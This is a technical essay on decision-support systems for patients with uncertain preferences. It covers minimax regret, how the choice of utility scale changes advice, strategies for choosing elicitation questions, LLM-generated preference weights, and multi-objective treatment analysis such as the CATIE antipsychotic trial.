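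As with the coin toss under the 0.3% limit, a patient could object that nobody receives the average, since the possible regret is 0.10 for those given A and 0.22 for those given B. Randomising makes most sense against an opponent who would exploit a predictable choice, and no opponent sets the patient's L. Grand-Clément notes that randomised treatment may be hard to explain to practitioners, since it leaves part of the decision to chance. A hospital choosing for thousands of patients with the same unknown L might have more use for randomising, because spreading patients over both treatments would limit the total loss.

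### The choice of unit changes the advice

All these calculations set the gain from relief at 1 for every L. They could equally have set the loss from death at 1, which would make no relief 0, death −1 and relief 1/L. For any particular patient, the two scales describe the same preferences, because the second is the first divided by L. But minimax regret compares regrets at different values of L, so changing the scale divides them by different numbers and can change which option has the smallest maximum regret.

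Suppose the system knows less about the patient, and L could be anywhere from 20 to 200. The table also includes a log-uniform prior, under which L is as likely to lie between 20 and 40 as between 40 and 80. This prior suits a ratio because if L is log-uniform, so is 1/L, and it therefore doesn't matter whether death is measured relative to relief or relief relative to death.

| Quantity, for L from 20 to 200 | Relief = 1 | Death = −1 |
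|---|---|---|
| Largest regret of A (at L = 200) | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| Largest regret of B (at L = 20) | 0.22 | 0.011 |
| Choice by minimax regret | B | A |
| Average lead of A over B, log-uniform prior | −0.013 | +0.0019 |
| Choice by average value | B | A |

Changing the unit from relief to death reverses the recommendation of both rules, even though the patient and the treatments are the same. When relief is the unit, the loss from A at L = 200 is large. Making death the unit divides each loss by L, so that loss shrinks by a factor of 200, while the loss from B at L = 20 shrinks by a factor of only 20. A mistake about a patient with L = 20 therefore counts ten times as much as before, relative to a mistake about a patient with L = 200.

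The Bayesian rule picks A if the mean of L is below 75 when relief is the unit, or if the harmonic mean is below 75 when death is the unit. (The harmonic mean is 1 divided by the average of 1/L, and it is lower than the ordinary mean unless L is known exactly.) The advice therefore depends on the unit whenever 75 falls between the two means, as it does for the log-uniform prior, whose means are 78 and 51. Minimax regret makes the same comparison using only the two ends of the range, whose ordinary mean is 110 and harmonic mean is 36. For the original range of 20 to 100, both means of the end points are below 75, so minimax regret picks A in either unit. With a uniform prior from 20 to 200, the means are 110 and 78, so the Bayesian rule picks B in either unit.

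Randomising does not avoid the problem. To minimise the largest regret over the range from 20 to 200, the system should give A with a probability of 31% if relief is the unit and 81% if death is the unit.

Maximin also depends on the zero point. Regret is a difference between two values under the same reward function, so moving the zero doesn't change it, but maximin compares the values themselves. On the scale used for QALYs, with death at 0 and relief at 1, the worst case for both treatments is L = 20. There A scores 0.986 and B scores 0.975, so maximin picks A, even for the range from 20 to 100. The worst case is now the patient whose untreated pain is worst, rather than the patient for whom death is worst, as it was on the original scale.

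Boutilier separately notes that decisions based on an average over utility functions depend on how each function is represented. The problem is easy to overlook because most systems fix a scale before they consider the uncertainty. Chajewska and colleagues give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0 for every patient, which here comes close to using death as the unit. With the log-uniform prior, their scale leads to choosing A. It also prevents one respondent who refuses all risk from dominating the average, because that respondent gives untreated pain a utility of 1.

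### What could justify a unit?

Asking more questions about risk will not identify the right unit, because a patient with L = 20 makes the same choices whether pain matters a lot to them or death matters little. The system is in effect comparing the losses of two possible patients, and utilities alone do not determine whether one person's loss is larger than another's.

The source of the uncertainty might help decide which value to hold fixed. If everyone agrees how bad the pain is but not how the patient regards dying, it makes sense to hold relief fixed and let the badness of death vary. The patient has also lived with the pain and knows it better than death. But if the system does not know how severe the pain is, a low L probably means that relief is worth more, and holding death fixed is more natural. Mulligan and colleagues' finding that the value of an improvement depends on how ill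 a person already is suggests that some of the variation in L comes from differences in severity. A designer could ask directly how severe the pain is, although turning the answer into a unit still requires assuming that equally severe pain is equally bad for different people.

A hospital might instead fix the unit for the sake of fairness. The QALY scale makes the gap between death and full health the same for everyone, so that nobody's life counts for more because they report stronger feelings. That is a reasonable principle for sharing resources among patients, but it is less clear why it should govern advice to one patient whose L is unknown.

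Philosophers face the same problem when they weigh moral theories that measure value in different units. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* discusses several ways to put such theories on one scale. Range normalisation makes the gap between the best and worst options equal for every theory. The paper tentatively argues for equalising the variance of the options' values instead, because this gives each theory equal influence.

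For the patient, equalising the range of the three outcomes leads to A when L is between 20 and 200, and so does equalising their variance if each outcome counts equally. Death is so much worse than the other outcomes that it largely determines the spread either way, so both methods come close to using death as the unit. But the paper recommends looking at all the choices a person might face, weighted by their likelihood. If most of those choices carried only tiny risks of death, differences in relief would account for most of the variance, and the unit would be close to relief again. A designer would therefore have to predict the patient's future choices to advise on this one.

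Rescaling for each decision would avoid that prediction, but the paper proves that any statistical method of this kind can produce cycles, recommending X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. When there are only two options, the method amounts to a vote in which each reward function is weighted by its probability. The median L then decides between any two treatments, so this patient's pairwise choices cannot form a cycle. Cycles can arise once two or more rewards are unknown, for the same reason that they can arise in majority voting. Voting also ignores how much better or worse one option is than the other. Under the log-uniform prior from 20 to 200, A has a 57% probability of being better and wins the vote, however bad it may be across the other 43% of the probability.

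A researcher who had worked on the question with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill concedes in the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that, in a certain sense, their search for a principled method failed. No unit seems right for every decision-support system. A designer can still compute the advice in both units, and needs to argue for one only if the results differ. The system could also report which treatment is best at each L and leave the choice to the patient.

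### Computing minimax regret over many steps

With two treatments and one unknown, a designer can work out the largest regret by hand. A treatment plan with ten states and five actions has nearly ten million policies that assign one action to each state, and up to 50 unknown rewards. Regan and Boutilier solve this larger problem by describing a policy through its visitation frequencies. The frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times that the process is in state s and takes action a, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy is then a simple sum:

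V = Σ r(s, a) · f(s, a).

The frequencies must be consistent with the transition probabilities. For every state s′,

Σ f(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · f(s, a),

where α(s′) is the chance of starting in s′, the sum on the left runs over the actions in s′, and the sum on the right runs over all states and actions. Any non-negative frequencies that satisfy these equations correspond to a policy, possibly a randomised one.

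The calculation is a game between two programs. The master program is a linear program that looks for the frequencies f with the smallest possible regret δ, but it considers only the objections found so far. Each objection consists of a reward function r and a rival policy g that does well under r, and it adds the constraint

r · g − r · f ≤ δ.

The adversary then searches the whole reward set for the r and g that maximize the regret of f. If that regret exceeds δ, the master adds the new pair as a constraint and solves its program again. Once the maximum regret equals δ, no pair can give f a higher regret, so f is a minimax regret policy.

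For the patient with L between 20 and 100, f reduces to the probability of giving A. If the master starts with B, the calculation takes three rounds.

| Round | Probability of A | Master's δ | Adversary's choice | Regret found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | L = 20, rival A | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | L = 100, rival B | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.07 | L = 20 or L = 100 | 0.07 |

Planners usually avoid such large programs by working backwards one step at a time. Regan and Boutilier explain that this fails here because it would let the adversary choose new rewards at every step, so a patient's L could be 100 this week and 20 the next. In both the master program and the adversary's problem, the rewards are unknown but constant.

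The adversary's search is the slow part because it multiplies two unknowns, the reward and the rival policy. Regan and Boutilier write it as a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state. Solving it exactly was practical only for small problems. Allowing the rival policy to randomize among actions removed those variables and made the calculation much faster, with an average error well under 10%. But this shortcut can miss the reward and rival policy that produce the most regret, so the reported regret may be too low. The exact method can also be stopped early, since the gap between the two programs shrank quickly in the first rounds.

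Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* speeds up the search by limiting the adversary to policies that are optimal for some reward function in the set, since it needs to consider no others. There can be very many of these, so the program builds up a partial list. If leaving out the others lowers the best attainable value by at most ε under any reward function, the resulting policy's largest regret is within 2ε of the minimum. In one test, about 500 policies brought ε below 1% of its starting value.

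Their earlier experiments also compared the rules by the regret that users would really have experienced, which a simulation can measure because it knows the true rewards. The minimax regret policies did much better than the maximin policies. But the random test problems drew all true rewards uniformly from one interval, so no outcome was a hundred times worse than the rest. The results say little about problems in which one rare outcome dominates the calculation. (The programs were also asking the simulated users questions, and minimax regret can help to choose those as well.)

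Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study cases where the uncertainty ends shortly before treatment starts. For example, a hospital may need to have every protocol approved before it knows which kind of patient it is treating. They prove that finding even one best policy is NP-hard if the policy may not randomise, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. In their tests, preparing a second policy reduced the largest regret more than adding any further policy did, often to nearly zero. For the patient, a hospital that prepares both A and B has no regret if it learns which side of 75 the patient's L is on before treatment, but preparing both has no benefit if it doesn't.

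### Percentiles and robust preferences

A percentile rule is less extreme than maximin. For each policy, it finds the value that the policy will meet or exceed with, say, 90% probability under a prior, and it picks the policy for which that value is highest. If the prior is uniform from 20 to 100, there is a 90% chance that L is at most 92. At that L, B is worth 0.41 and A 0.34, so the rule picks B. If the designer asks for only 50% confidence, the relevant L is 60 and the rule picks A. The choice switches at 69%, and it is hard to justify using 65% rather than 75%, or the reverse, for a patient. Regan and Boutilier, who describe a version by Erick Delage and Shie Mannor, note that the rule is neither fully Bayesian nor able to bound the user's loss. At 90% confidence, it also ignores how bad the results are in the remaining 10% of cases.

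In operations research, preference robust optimisation applies maximin to sets of utility functions. According to *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026), the analyst collects partial information, such as choices between lotteries or a general aversion to risk, and keeps every utility function that fits it. The analyst then chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected utility across these functions. The paper traces the approach to Maccheroni, who worked out which preferences lead to such worst-case choices. His result justifies maximin for people who are cautious in the way his conditions describe, but it does not show that a system should be cautious on behalf of a patient who has said nothing about how to handle uncertainty over L.

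Most of this research assumes expected utility. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, extend it to prospect theory, so the set covers different ways of weighting probabilities as well as valuing gains and losses. In their finance application, they look for the smallest amount of cash that would make a risky position acceptable under every combination that fits a decision maker's choices. They test the method on simulated choices.

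It is also unclear which theory describes the patient's answers. An answer of 1% in a standard gamble gave L = 99 at face value and about 24 after correcting for loss aversion and probability weighting. A system that is unsure about the correction could use the range from 24 to 99. Maximin, with relief as the unit and no relief at zero, then picks B, while minimax regret picks A in either unit. But Zhang and colleagues also apply the distorted probabilities to the final decision. For a patient, that would mean treating their tendency to exaggerate small risks as part of what they want. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker would use prospect theory only to interpret the answers, and then choose the treatment by expected utility.

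The choice of rule often affects decisions in applied work too. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had language models play patients, clinicians and managers, and used their answers to weigh waiting times against staff time and cost. They then compared plans based on the average weights with plans based on the worst case over a set of plausible weights. The two approaches led to different appointment schedules in 10 of 16 comparisons and different emergency department plans in 5 of 6.

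Those results do not show which plans were better, because the researchers had no human preferences to check them against. The language models' choices between emergency department plans also depended largely on which plan came first. The plans' outcomes helped predict the choices for only two of the six combinations of model and role. A set of weights estimated from such choices partly reflects presentation order, so planning for the worst case in that set may guard against preferences that no patient has.

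## Which questions should the system ask?

If a patient's L lies between 20 and 100, a system only needs to find out whether it is above or below 75 to choose between treatments A and B.

Suppose the system asks whether the patient would accept a 1.6% risk of death for otherwise certain relief. A patient with L = 60, the midpoint of the range, would be indifferent at that risk. A patient who says yes has an L below 60 and should take A. But if the patient says no, L is between 60 and 100, and either treatment could still be better. Asking instead about a 1.3% risk, which corresponds to L = 75, settles the choice whatever the answer.

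A system that keeps asking about the midpoint of the remaining range also finds the best option, by asking about L = 60, then 80, 70 and 75 if necessary. If every L from 20 to 100 is equally likely, it needs just under two questions on average and never more than four. It asks few unnecessary questions here because there is only one unknown. But a treatment plan may have 50 unknown rewards, many of which don't affect which plan is best.

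### Halving the gaps

Regan and Boutilier have the system ask whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least some number b. A designer can rephrase the question as a standard gamble, so the user doesn't have to think in rewards. Each answer either raises the lower bound on that reward or lowers the upper bound. The number b is always the midpoint between the bounds, so the system only has to choose which reward to ask about.

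Their first rule, halve largest gap, picks the reward with the greatest distance Δ(s, a) between its bounds. Their other rule, called current solution, also considers how often a policy collects each reward. It picks the state and action with the highest value of

max{ f(s, a) · Δ(s, a), g(s, a) · Δ(s, a) },

where f gives the visitation frequencies of the minimax regret policy and g those of the rival policy that causes it the most regret. If neither policy ever collects a reward, learning more about it can't reduce the regret between them.

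The two rules can differ sharply when one outcome is rare and severe. Suppose that A also makes 60% of patients drowsy, and that the penalty for drowsiness is somewhere between 0 and 1 on the scale where relief is worth 1. The gap is 80 for death and 1 for drowsiness, so under the "halve largest gap" rule the system would ask seven questions about death before it asked one about drowsiness. If A is the rival policy, the "current solution" rule multiplies the gap for death by 0.005, which gives 0.4, and the gap for drowsiness by 0.6, which gives 0.6. The system therefore asks about drowsiness first.

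In simulations first published in 2009, Regan and Boutilier tested the current solution strategy on 20 small random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. It found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average. It had already found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50, and the rest were needed for the proof. The system asked no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight about a few of them. At the end, 67.8% of the initial uncertainty remained, measured by the total length of the ranges. The halve largest gap strategy left 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

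In the larger problem of sharing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions. The questions chosen by the current solution strategy covered only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs, compared with 68% for a version that planned by maximin. In all these tests, the simulated users made no errors because the program took their answers from the true reward function.

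Midpoints also depend on the scale. If death is 0 and relief is 1, untreated pain is worth between 0.952 and 0.990 to the patient. The midpoint is 0.971, which corresponds to a 2.9% risk of death and an L of about 34 instead of 60. The question that decides between A and B is the same on both scales.

*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) applies a form of gap-halving to utilities over a quantity such as money. It finds the amount whose highest and lowest possible utilities are furthest apart, then asks the user to choose between that amount for certain and a gamble between two fixed amounts, with odds set to halve the gap. An older method picked the certain amount at random. The paper proves that the possible utility functions eventually narrow down to the true one if the user is averse to risk, the function is not too steep and the user's preferences don't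 change. In simulated tests, they narrowed much faster than under three earlier methods. However, the guarantee covers the whole utility function, and a user with one decision to make may need only a small part of it.

### The value of an answer

Chajewska and colleagues choose questions by their value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the decision. For a yes-or-no question it equals

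P(yes) · V(best choice after yes) + P(no) · V(best choice after no) − V(best choice now).

The table gives this value for four questions, assuming that every L from 20 to 100 is equally likely.

| Risk of death in the question | L at which the patient is indifferent | Choice after yes | Choice after no | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 40 | A | A | 0 |
| 1.6% | 60 | A | B | 0.010 |
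| 1.3% | 75 | A | B | 0.016 |
| 1.1% | 90 | A | B | 0.010 |

The 2.4% question is worthless because the system would recommend A after either answer. The 1.3% question is worth as much as an extra 1.6 percentage points of relief. Learning L exactly would be worth no more, since the patient has nothing else to decide.

Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable question about any one outcome always lies at a point where two strategies tie. In the patient's case, moving the question from L = 60 to L = 75 changes the advice only for people whose L lies between those figures, who now get A, the better option for them. The proof also makes the search practical, because the program has to check only a limited number of tie points instead of every possible probability.

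They tested the method on prenatal testing decisions, using utilities that an earlier study had recorded from 51 pregnant women. The model had 108 outcomes, too many to ask about one by one. The program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions under a loose stopping rule and 5.9 to 9.0 under a stricter one, depending on the mother's age. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the average loss compared with the best strategy was at most 0.04 under the loose rule and 0.015 under the strict one. But the largest single loss under the loose rule was 0.28, so a prior taken from other women can lead to a poor choice for someone with unusual preferences. The program also took its answers from the recorded utilities, so the test doesn't show how the women would have responded to its questions.

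### Planning several questions ahead

A system that evaluates questions one at a time can miss a useful series. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with seven outcomes, the first six arranged in a circle. The user values two neighbouring outcomes in the circle at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each. All six neighbouring pairs are equally likely to be the favoured one. For each pair, there is a decision that leads to either outcome with equal probability. A seventh decision guarantees the seventh outcome, a safe option worth about 0.75.

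Suppose the system asks whether the user loves outcome 6. If the answer is yes, two pairs remain, and guessing between them is worth about 0.73, still less than the safe option. If the answer is no, guessing is worth even less. The system would take the safe option after either answer, so the question has no value on its own, and a system that looks one question ahead asks nothing. Yet two or three well-chosen questions would identify the pair and raise the value to 0.95. In Boutilier's test, each question reduced the value by 0.02, so the series was easily worth asking.

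Boutilier therefore treats the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is an MDP whose state the decision-maker cannot see and has to infer from signals. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. The system can ask a question, which has a cost and may get a wrong answer, or end the interview by making a decision. If P is the system's current probability distribution over utility functions, the value of the interview is

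V(P) is the larger of the expected utility of the best decision now and the highest value, over all questions q, of −c(q) + γ · Σ Pr(answer) · V(P after that answer).

The system stops asking when no question, even with the questions that might follow it, would improve the decision enough to justify asking it. Calculating the best questions exactly is impractical because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and questions. Boutilier's approximation took about three hours to prepare for a problem with four outcomes, but could then choose each question almost instantly. It also sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

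### Asking only when two actions cannot be ranked

Interactive value iteration, which Paul Weng and Bruno Zanuttini proposed in 2013, asks the user questions during planning. The user first ranks the possible rewards without giving them numbers. The planner then runs value iteration as usual, but represents each course of action by the expected number of times it yields each reward. When it has to choose between two actions, it checks whether one is better under every set of numbers that fits the ranking and the user's earlier answers. If neither is, it asks the user to compare the two collections of rewards.

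For treatments A and B, the user would compare only the outcomes that differ among 1,000 patients: 300 reliefs and 4 deaths against 304 cases of continued pain. The planner produces this question, which is the L = 75 question, without calculating a threshold. In longer problems, the collections of outcomes can contain fractions, such as 0.37 of a week in pain, which are harder to picture.

The original algorithm asks more questions than it needs to. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* presents a planner that asks fewer. It waits until it has described every action before asking for comparisons, since two actions need no comparison if a third is better than both. It also asks the most informative questions first, and tolerates small errors in early rounds that later rounds will correct. In a server problem with 90 states, these changes reduced the average number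 of questions from 189 to 66. In a simulation of prompting a person with dementia through a task such as handwashing, they reduced it from 170 to 71. The number of questions depended much more on the number of different rewards than on the number of states, so designers can reduce it by distinguishing fewer kinds of outcome. Simulated users gave all the answers, and 66 comparisons would still be a lot for a patient.

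### Which format is easiest to answer?

The system could ask the same patient several kinds of question. The ranking in the table includes the treatment with 60% relief and a 0.3% risk of death, here called C.

| Format | Example | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | Would you accept a 1.6% risk of death for otherwise certain relief? | Whether L is below 60 |
| Pair | Do you prefer A or B? | Whether L is below 75 |
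| Ranking | Put A, B and C in order. | Whether L is below 50, from 50 to 75, from 75 to 100, or higher |
| Whole policies | Would you take B only, or B and then A if B fails? | Whether L is below 160 |

Ranking three treatments can also reveal that no L fits, as when a patient puts C first. A single yes-or-no question can't show this.

Regan and Boutilier suggest summarising each policy by how often the important events would happen, so that whole policies are easier to compare. They did not test such summaries on people.

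*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) compares question formats with human participants. The program estimates the user's utility function from comparisons and repeatedly adds an option that looks promising. In the pairwise format, the user compares each new option with the best one so far. In the ranking format, the user inserts it into an ordered list. In the clustering format, the user sorts the options into a single best option, good options and bad options.

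With simulated users, ranking generally found the best options and pairwise comparison did worst, especially when the answers were noisy. But fifty online participants found about equally good options with every format when they chose between job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days worked from home. They spent a minute on each format and answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 of the other kinds. Most preferred ranking, although slightly more of them found it too much effort, and clustering was the least popular. Participants were following a written description of someone else's preferences, so they didn't have to work out their own.

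In the same project, two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used the program to choose among 75 signal settings for one of the city's busiest areas. The settings differed on 11 measures of delays and queues. The experts decided when to stop.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Format used first | Pairs | Ranking |
| Pairwise questions | 22 | 20 |
| Ranking questions | 8 | 12 |
| Time on pairs | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
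| Time on ranking | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking to pairwise comparison, and only ranking led them to the same setting. Each spent longer on the format they used first, so the times don't show which is quicker. The study had two participants and no independent measure of what they wanted, so it is better evidence that busy professionals will use such a tool than that ranking gives more accurate results. None of these tasks involved a small chance of a terrible outcome.

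### Letting a language model supply the weights

A language model can produce weights without asking the user to compare options. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) argues for this when people choose from a long list, such as flights or exam timetables. The user describes their priorities in words. The model then either turns the description into weights, which it revises over several rounds, or picks the best option from each of several small batches and then chooses among those.

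The weights may depend on which model the designer uses. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most likely answers settled quickly over repeated questioning, but the models disagreed widely with one another. A designer who asks only one model the same question many times could therefore mistake its consistency for accuracy.

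Huang and Diggans found that the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that prompts could greatly change how much models would pay for features of a hotel room. The two findings are compatible because the hotel study also varied the information about the user in the prompt. Some of that change is desirable, since a model should respond to information about the person it is choosing for.

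A model's stated weights may also differ from the ones it acts on. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated language models' weights from standard preference questions and from how the models played strategic games. Every model gave the environment a high weight in the questions but a substantially lower one in the games.

Asking several simulated people to discuss the weights may not help. Boresta and colleagues had a language model play three members of a clinic's staff, who rated the importance of waiting time, idle time and overtime. In all 12 combinations of role and clinic conditions, each role at first gave its own main concern more weight than the other roles did. After three rounds of exchanging scores, this was clearly true in only 3 combinations, and the difference had reversed in 6. A fixed formula that moved the scores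 towards their average kept the roles in the same order.

Variation in the weights changes a decision only if it crosses a threshold where two options tie. In Boresta and colleagues' emergency department example, two plans tie when waiting time has a weight of 0.658. For one simulated manager, the best single estimate of the weight was 0.645 and the average over resampled data was 0.662, so they selected different plans. At the higher weight, choosing the wrong plan made the score only 0.2% worse. If one model gave the patient an L of 50 and another an L of 100, the advice would also switch, but following the wrong model would be 0.10 worse for the patient, equivalent to a 10-point drop in the chance of relief.

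Some of the estimated weights contained almost no information. For a smaller model playing a patient, the interval for the weight on waiting time ran from 0 to 1. In 6 of 30 tests across its three roles, that model also chose an option that was worse on both measures. A more cautious system would use a language model to turn the patient's own description into a wide starting range for L, and then ask the patient the 1.3% question.

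### Wrong answers and when to stop

A system that treats every answer as certain can't recover from a mistake. Suppose a patient with L = 50 misreads the 1.3% question and says no. The system concludes that L is above 75, calculates a maximum regret of zero and recommends B, which leaves the patient 0.10 worse off. Regan and Boutilier leave wrong answers to future work, but they let users say "I'm not sure", and take this to mean that the reward is close to the number in the question. However, a patient with unsettled preferences might be unsure about every risk from 1% to 4.8%.

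In Boutilier's model, each type of question has an error rate. If 3% of answers are wrong, a "no" to the 1.3% question still leaves a 6% chance that L is below 75, and the question's value falls from 0.016 to 0.013. If more than about 17% are wrong, a single answer has no value, because the system should recommend A whatever the patient says.

Assuming a fixed error rate probably exaggerates the harm from wrong answers. Chajewska and colleagues point out that people make most mistakes near their indifference point, where mistakes do little harm. A patient with L = 70 who wrongly refuses the 1.3% risk loses only 0.02, while a patient with L = 20 would lose 0.22. The program's questions about prenatal testing were easier to answer because they were usually far from the woman's indifference point, by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The patient's questions can't be that easy, because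 every useful question about L concerns a risk between 1% and 4.8% and is therefore within 0.04 of the indifference point.

Repeating a question helps if the errors in the answers are random, but not if the wording biases every answer in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues try to address one source of bias by choosing each question to rule out combinations of values and probability weightings. Extra questions can also tire people and make their answers less reliable.

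The stopping rules follow from the methods for choosing questions. Regan and Boutilier stop when the largest possible regret is acceptably small, Chajewska and colleagues stop when the expected loss is acceptably small, and Boutilier stops when further questions would not improve the decision enough to justify asking them. These rules can lead to different actions. Before any question is asked, A has an expected loss of 0.016 and a largest possible regret of 0.10. With a tolerance of 0.02, a system that uses expected loss would recommend A immediately, despite a 31% chance that B is better, while a system that uses regret would ask the 1.3% question.

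When one outcome is far worse than the rest, the meaning of a tolerance of 0.02 depends heavily on the scale. With relief at 1 and no relief at 0, it means two percentage points of relief. On the worst-to-best scale that Chajewska and colleagues and Boutilier use, it means two percentage points of extra risk of death, if death is the worst outcome. On that scale, the patient loses at most about 0.01 from the wrong treatment, so a system with this tolerance would never ask anything. The penalty for asking a question has the same problem. Boutilier's tests set it between 0.01 and 0.08 per question, which is harmless in an abstract example, but for this patient even the lowest penalty would mean accepting an extra 1% risk of death to avoid answering one question. Designers can prevent this by setting both the tolerance and the penalty in terms of something the patient would recognise, such as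 the chance of relief they would give up to skip a question.

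## When should the system show options or defer instead of recommending?

A system can also skip the questions and give the patient the facts. Among 1,000 patients, treatment A relieves 800 and kills 5, and treatment B relieves 500 and kills 1. The system can add that A suits anyone who would accept more than about a 1.3% risk of death for otherwise certain relief, and that B suits everyone else. The patient still has to weigh death against pain themselves, but the system never needs to know their L.

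The 1.3% threshold is based on an estimate that A's risk of death is 0.4 percentage points higher than B's. The threshold would be 0.7% if the true difference were 0.2 points, and 2.6% if it were 0.8 points. Trials rarely measure such small risks precisely, so the system should give a range for the threshold.

### Solving for every preference at once

Lizotte and colleagues call this approach "inverse preference elicitation". Their program doesn't start with a patient's preferences and look for the best treatment. It takes each treatment and finds the preferences for which that treatment is best. With two rewards, r₀ and r₁, the combined reward is

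r = (1 − δ) · r₀ + δ · r₁,

where δ is the weight on r₁ and lies between 0 and 1. At the last step of a process, the value of each action is a straight line in δ, so the program only needs its values at the two ends. Their example has four actions.

| Action | Value at δ = 0 | Value at δ = 1 | Best when δ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Below 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Between 0.43 and 0.75 |
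| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Never |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Above 0.75 |

The highest line at each δ gives the value of the state. This function consists of straight pieces that join where the best action changes. The program then works backwards through the earlier steps, and for each action it averages the functions of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the immediate reward. The result again consists of straight pieces, and choosing the best action can add new joins.

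Suppose the patient can have up to two treatments, one after the other, with the same odds each time, and only the final outcome counts. There are seven possible plans, including no treatment, but one of the same four is always best, whatever the value of L.

| Plan | Relief | Death | Best when L is | Acceptable risk of death for sure relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A again if it fails | 95.6% | 0.60% | Below 23 | Above 4.2% |
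| B, then A if it fails | 89.9% | 0.35% | 23 to 75 | 1.3% to 4.2% |
| B, then B again if it fails | 75.0% | 0.15% | 75 to 500 | 0.2% to 1.3% |
| No treatment | 0% | 0% | Above 500 | Below 0.2% |

The thresholds of 75 and 500 come from the second treatment, and comparing first treatments adds a threshold at 23. A patient with L = 50 should take A if only one treatment is possible, but should start with B if a second is possible. Taking A and then B gives 89.8% relief with a 0.52% risk of death, which is worse on both counts than taking B and then A.

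The number of straight pieces can grow exponentially with the number of steps. But in Lizotte and colleagues' application, neighbouring pieces usually led to the same treatment, so the advice was much simpler than the calculation.

A weight between 0 and 1 is a poor way to present a rare, severe outcome. If relief scores 1 and death scores −1, A beats B for every weight δ below 0.987. A patient moving a slider from 0 to 1 would see A come out ahead over almost the whole range. A program that tried δ in steps of 0.1 would find B only at δ = 1, where relief counts for nothing. Lizotte and colleagues demonstrate the same problem by multiplying one of their rewards by 50, which leaves two of three drugs with only narrow ranges near δ = 0. Their exact method still finds all three drugs, in the same order. Counting a death as −50 would move the patient's threshold to δ = 0.6, but a weight of 0.6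 would mean little to the patient, who could more easily interpret an acceptable risk of death.

### The schizophrenia analysis

Lizotte and colleagues applied the method to CATIE, an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs. Most patients started on one of five drugs, chosen at random. Those who stopped could switch to another drug, chosen at random from a list that depended on why they had stopped. One reward measured symptoms and the other body mass index (BMI), because many of these drugs cause weight gain. Both were percentiles, so δ = 0.5 meant that one percentile of symptoms was worth one percentile of BMI.

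| Decision | Best if only symptoms count | Best if only BMI counts | Never best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Perphenazine, quetiapine |
| Next drug, after side effects | Olanzapine, or risperidone if symptoms are milder | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine |
| Next drug, after poor symptom control | Clozapine | One of olanzapine, risperidone and quetiapine | None |

For patients whose symptoms had been poorly controlled, clozapine was best unless they cared strongly about their weight. The researchers then added quality of life as a third reward. For patients with average symptoms who had stopped a drug because of side effects, the best choice depended mostly on how much importance was given to BMI. The balance between symptoms and quality of life usually made no difference, probably because the two tend to improve together. A system could therefore ask such a patient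 about weight gain and skip the harder question of how important symptom relief is relative to quality of life.

With the third reward, the analysis also no longer ruled out any starting drug for all patients, so which drugs look useless depends on which outcomes the designers include. For example, the researchers describe clozapine as a last resort that is much more toxic than the alternatives. None of the three rewards measures toxicity, so a patient who fears it has no weight to adjust. The analysis also didn't correct for missing data or estimate the uncertainty in its recommendations, and it assigned a single best drug to almost every preference even when two drugs were nearly equal.

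### Options that no weighting selects

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Every policy that is best for some set of positive weights is Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies are not best for any such set. Lizotte and Laber give an example with four treatments, scored here on effectiveness and freedom from side effects.

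| Treatment | Effectiveness | Freedom from side effects | Pareto-optimal? | Best for some weighting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 4.9 | 4.9 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | No | No |

With weights that sum to one, treatment 3 always scores 4.9. The scores of treatments 1 and 2 always average 5, so at least one of them scores higher than treatment 3. A method that considers only weighted sums will therefore never show treatment 3, although a patient who wants to avoid both poor symptom control and severe side effects might well choose it. Similarly, whatever the weights, A or B scores higher than treatment C from earlier (60% relief, 0.3% risk of death).

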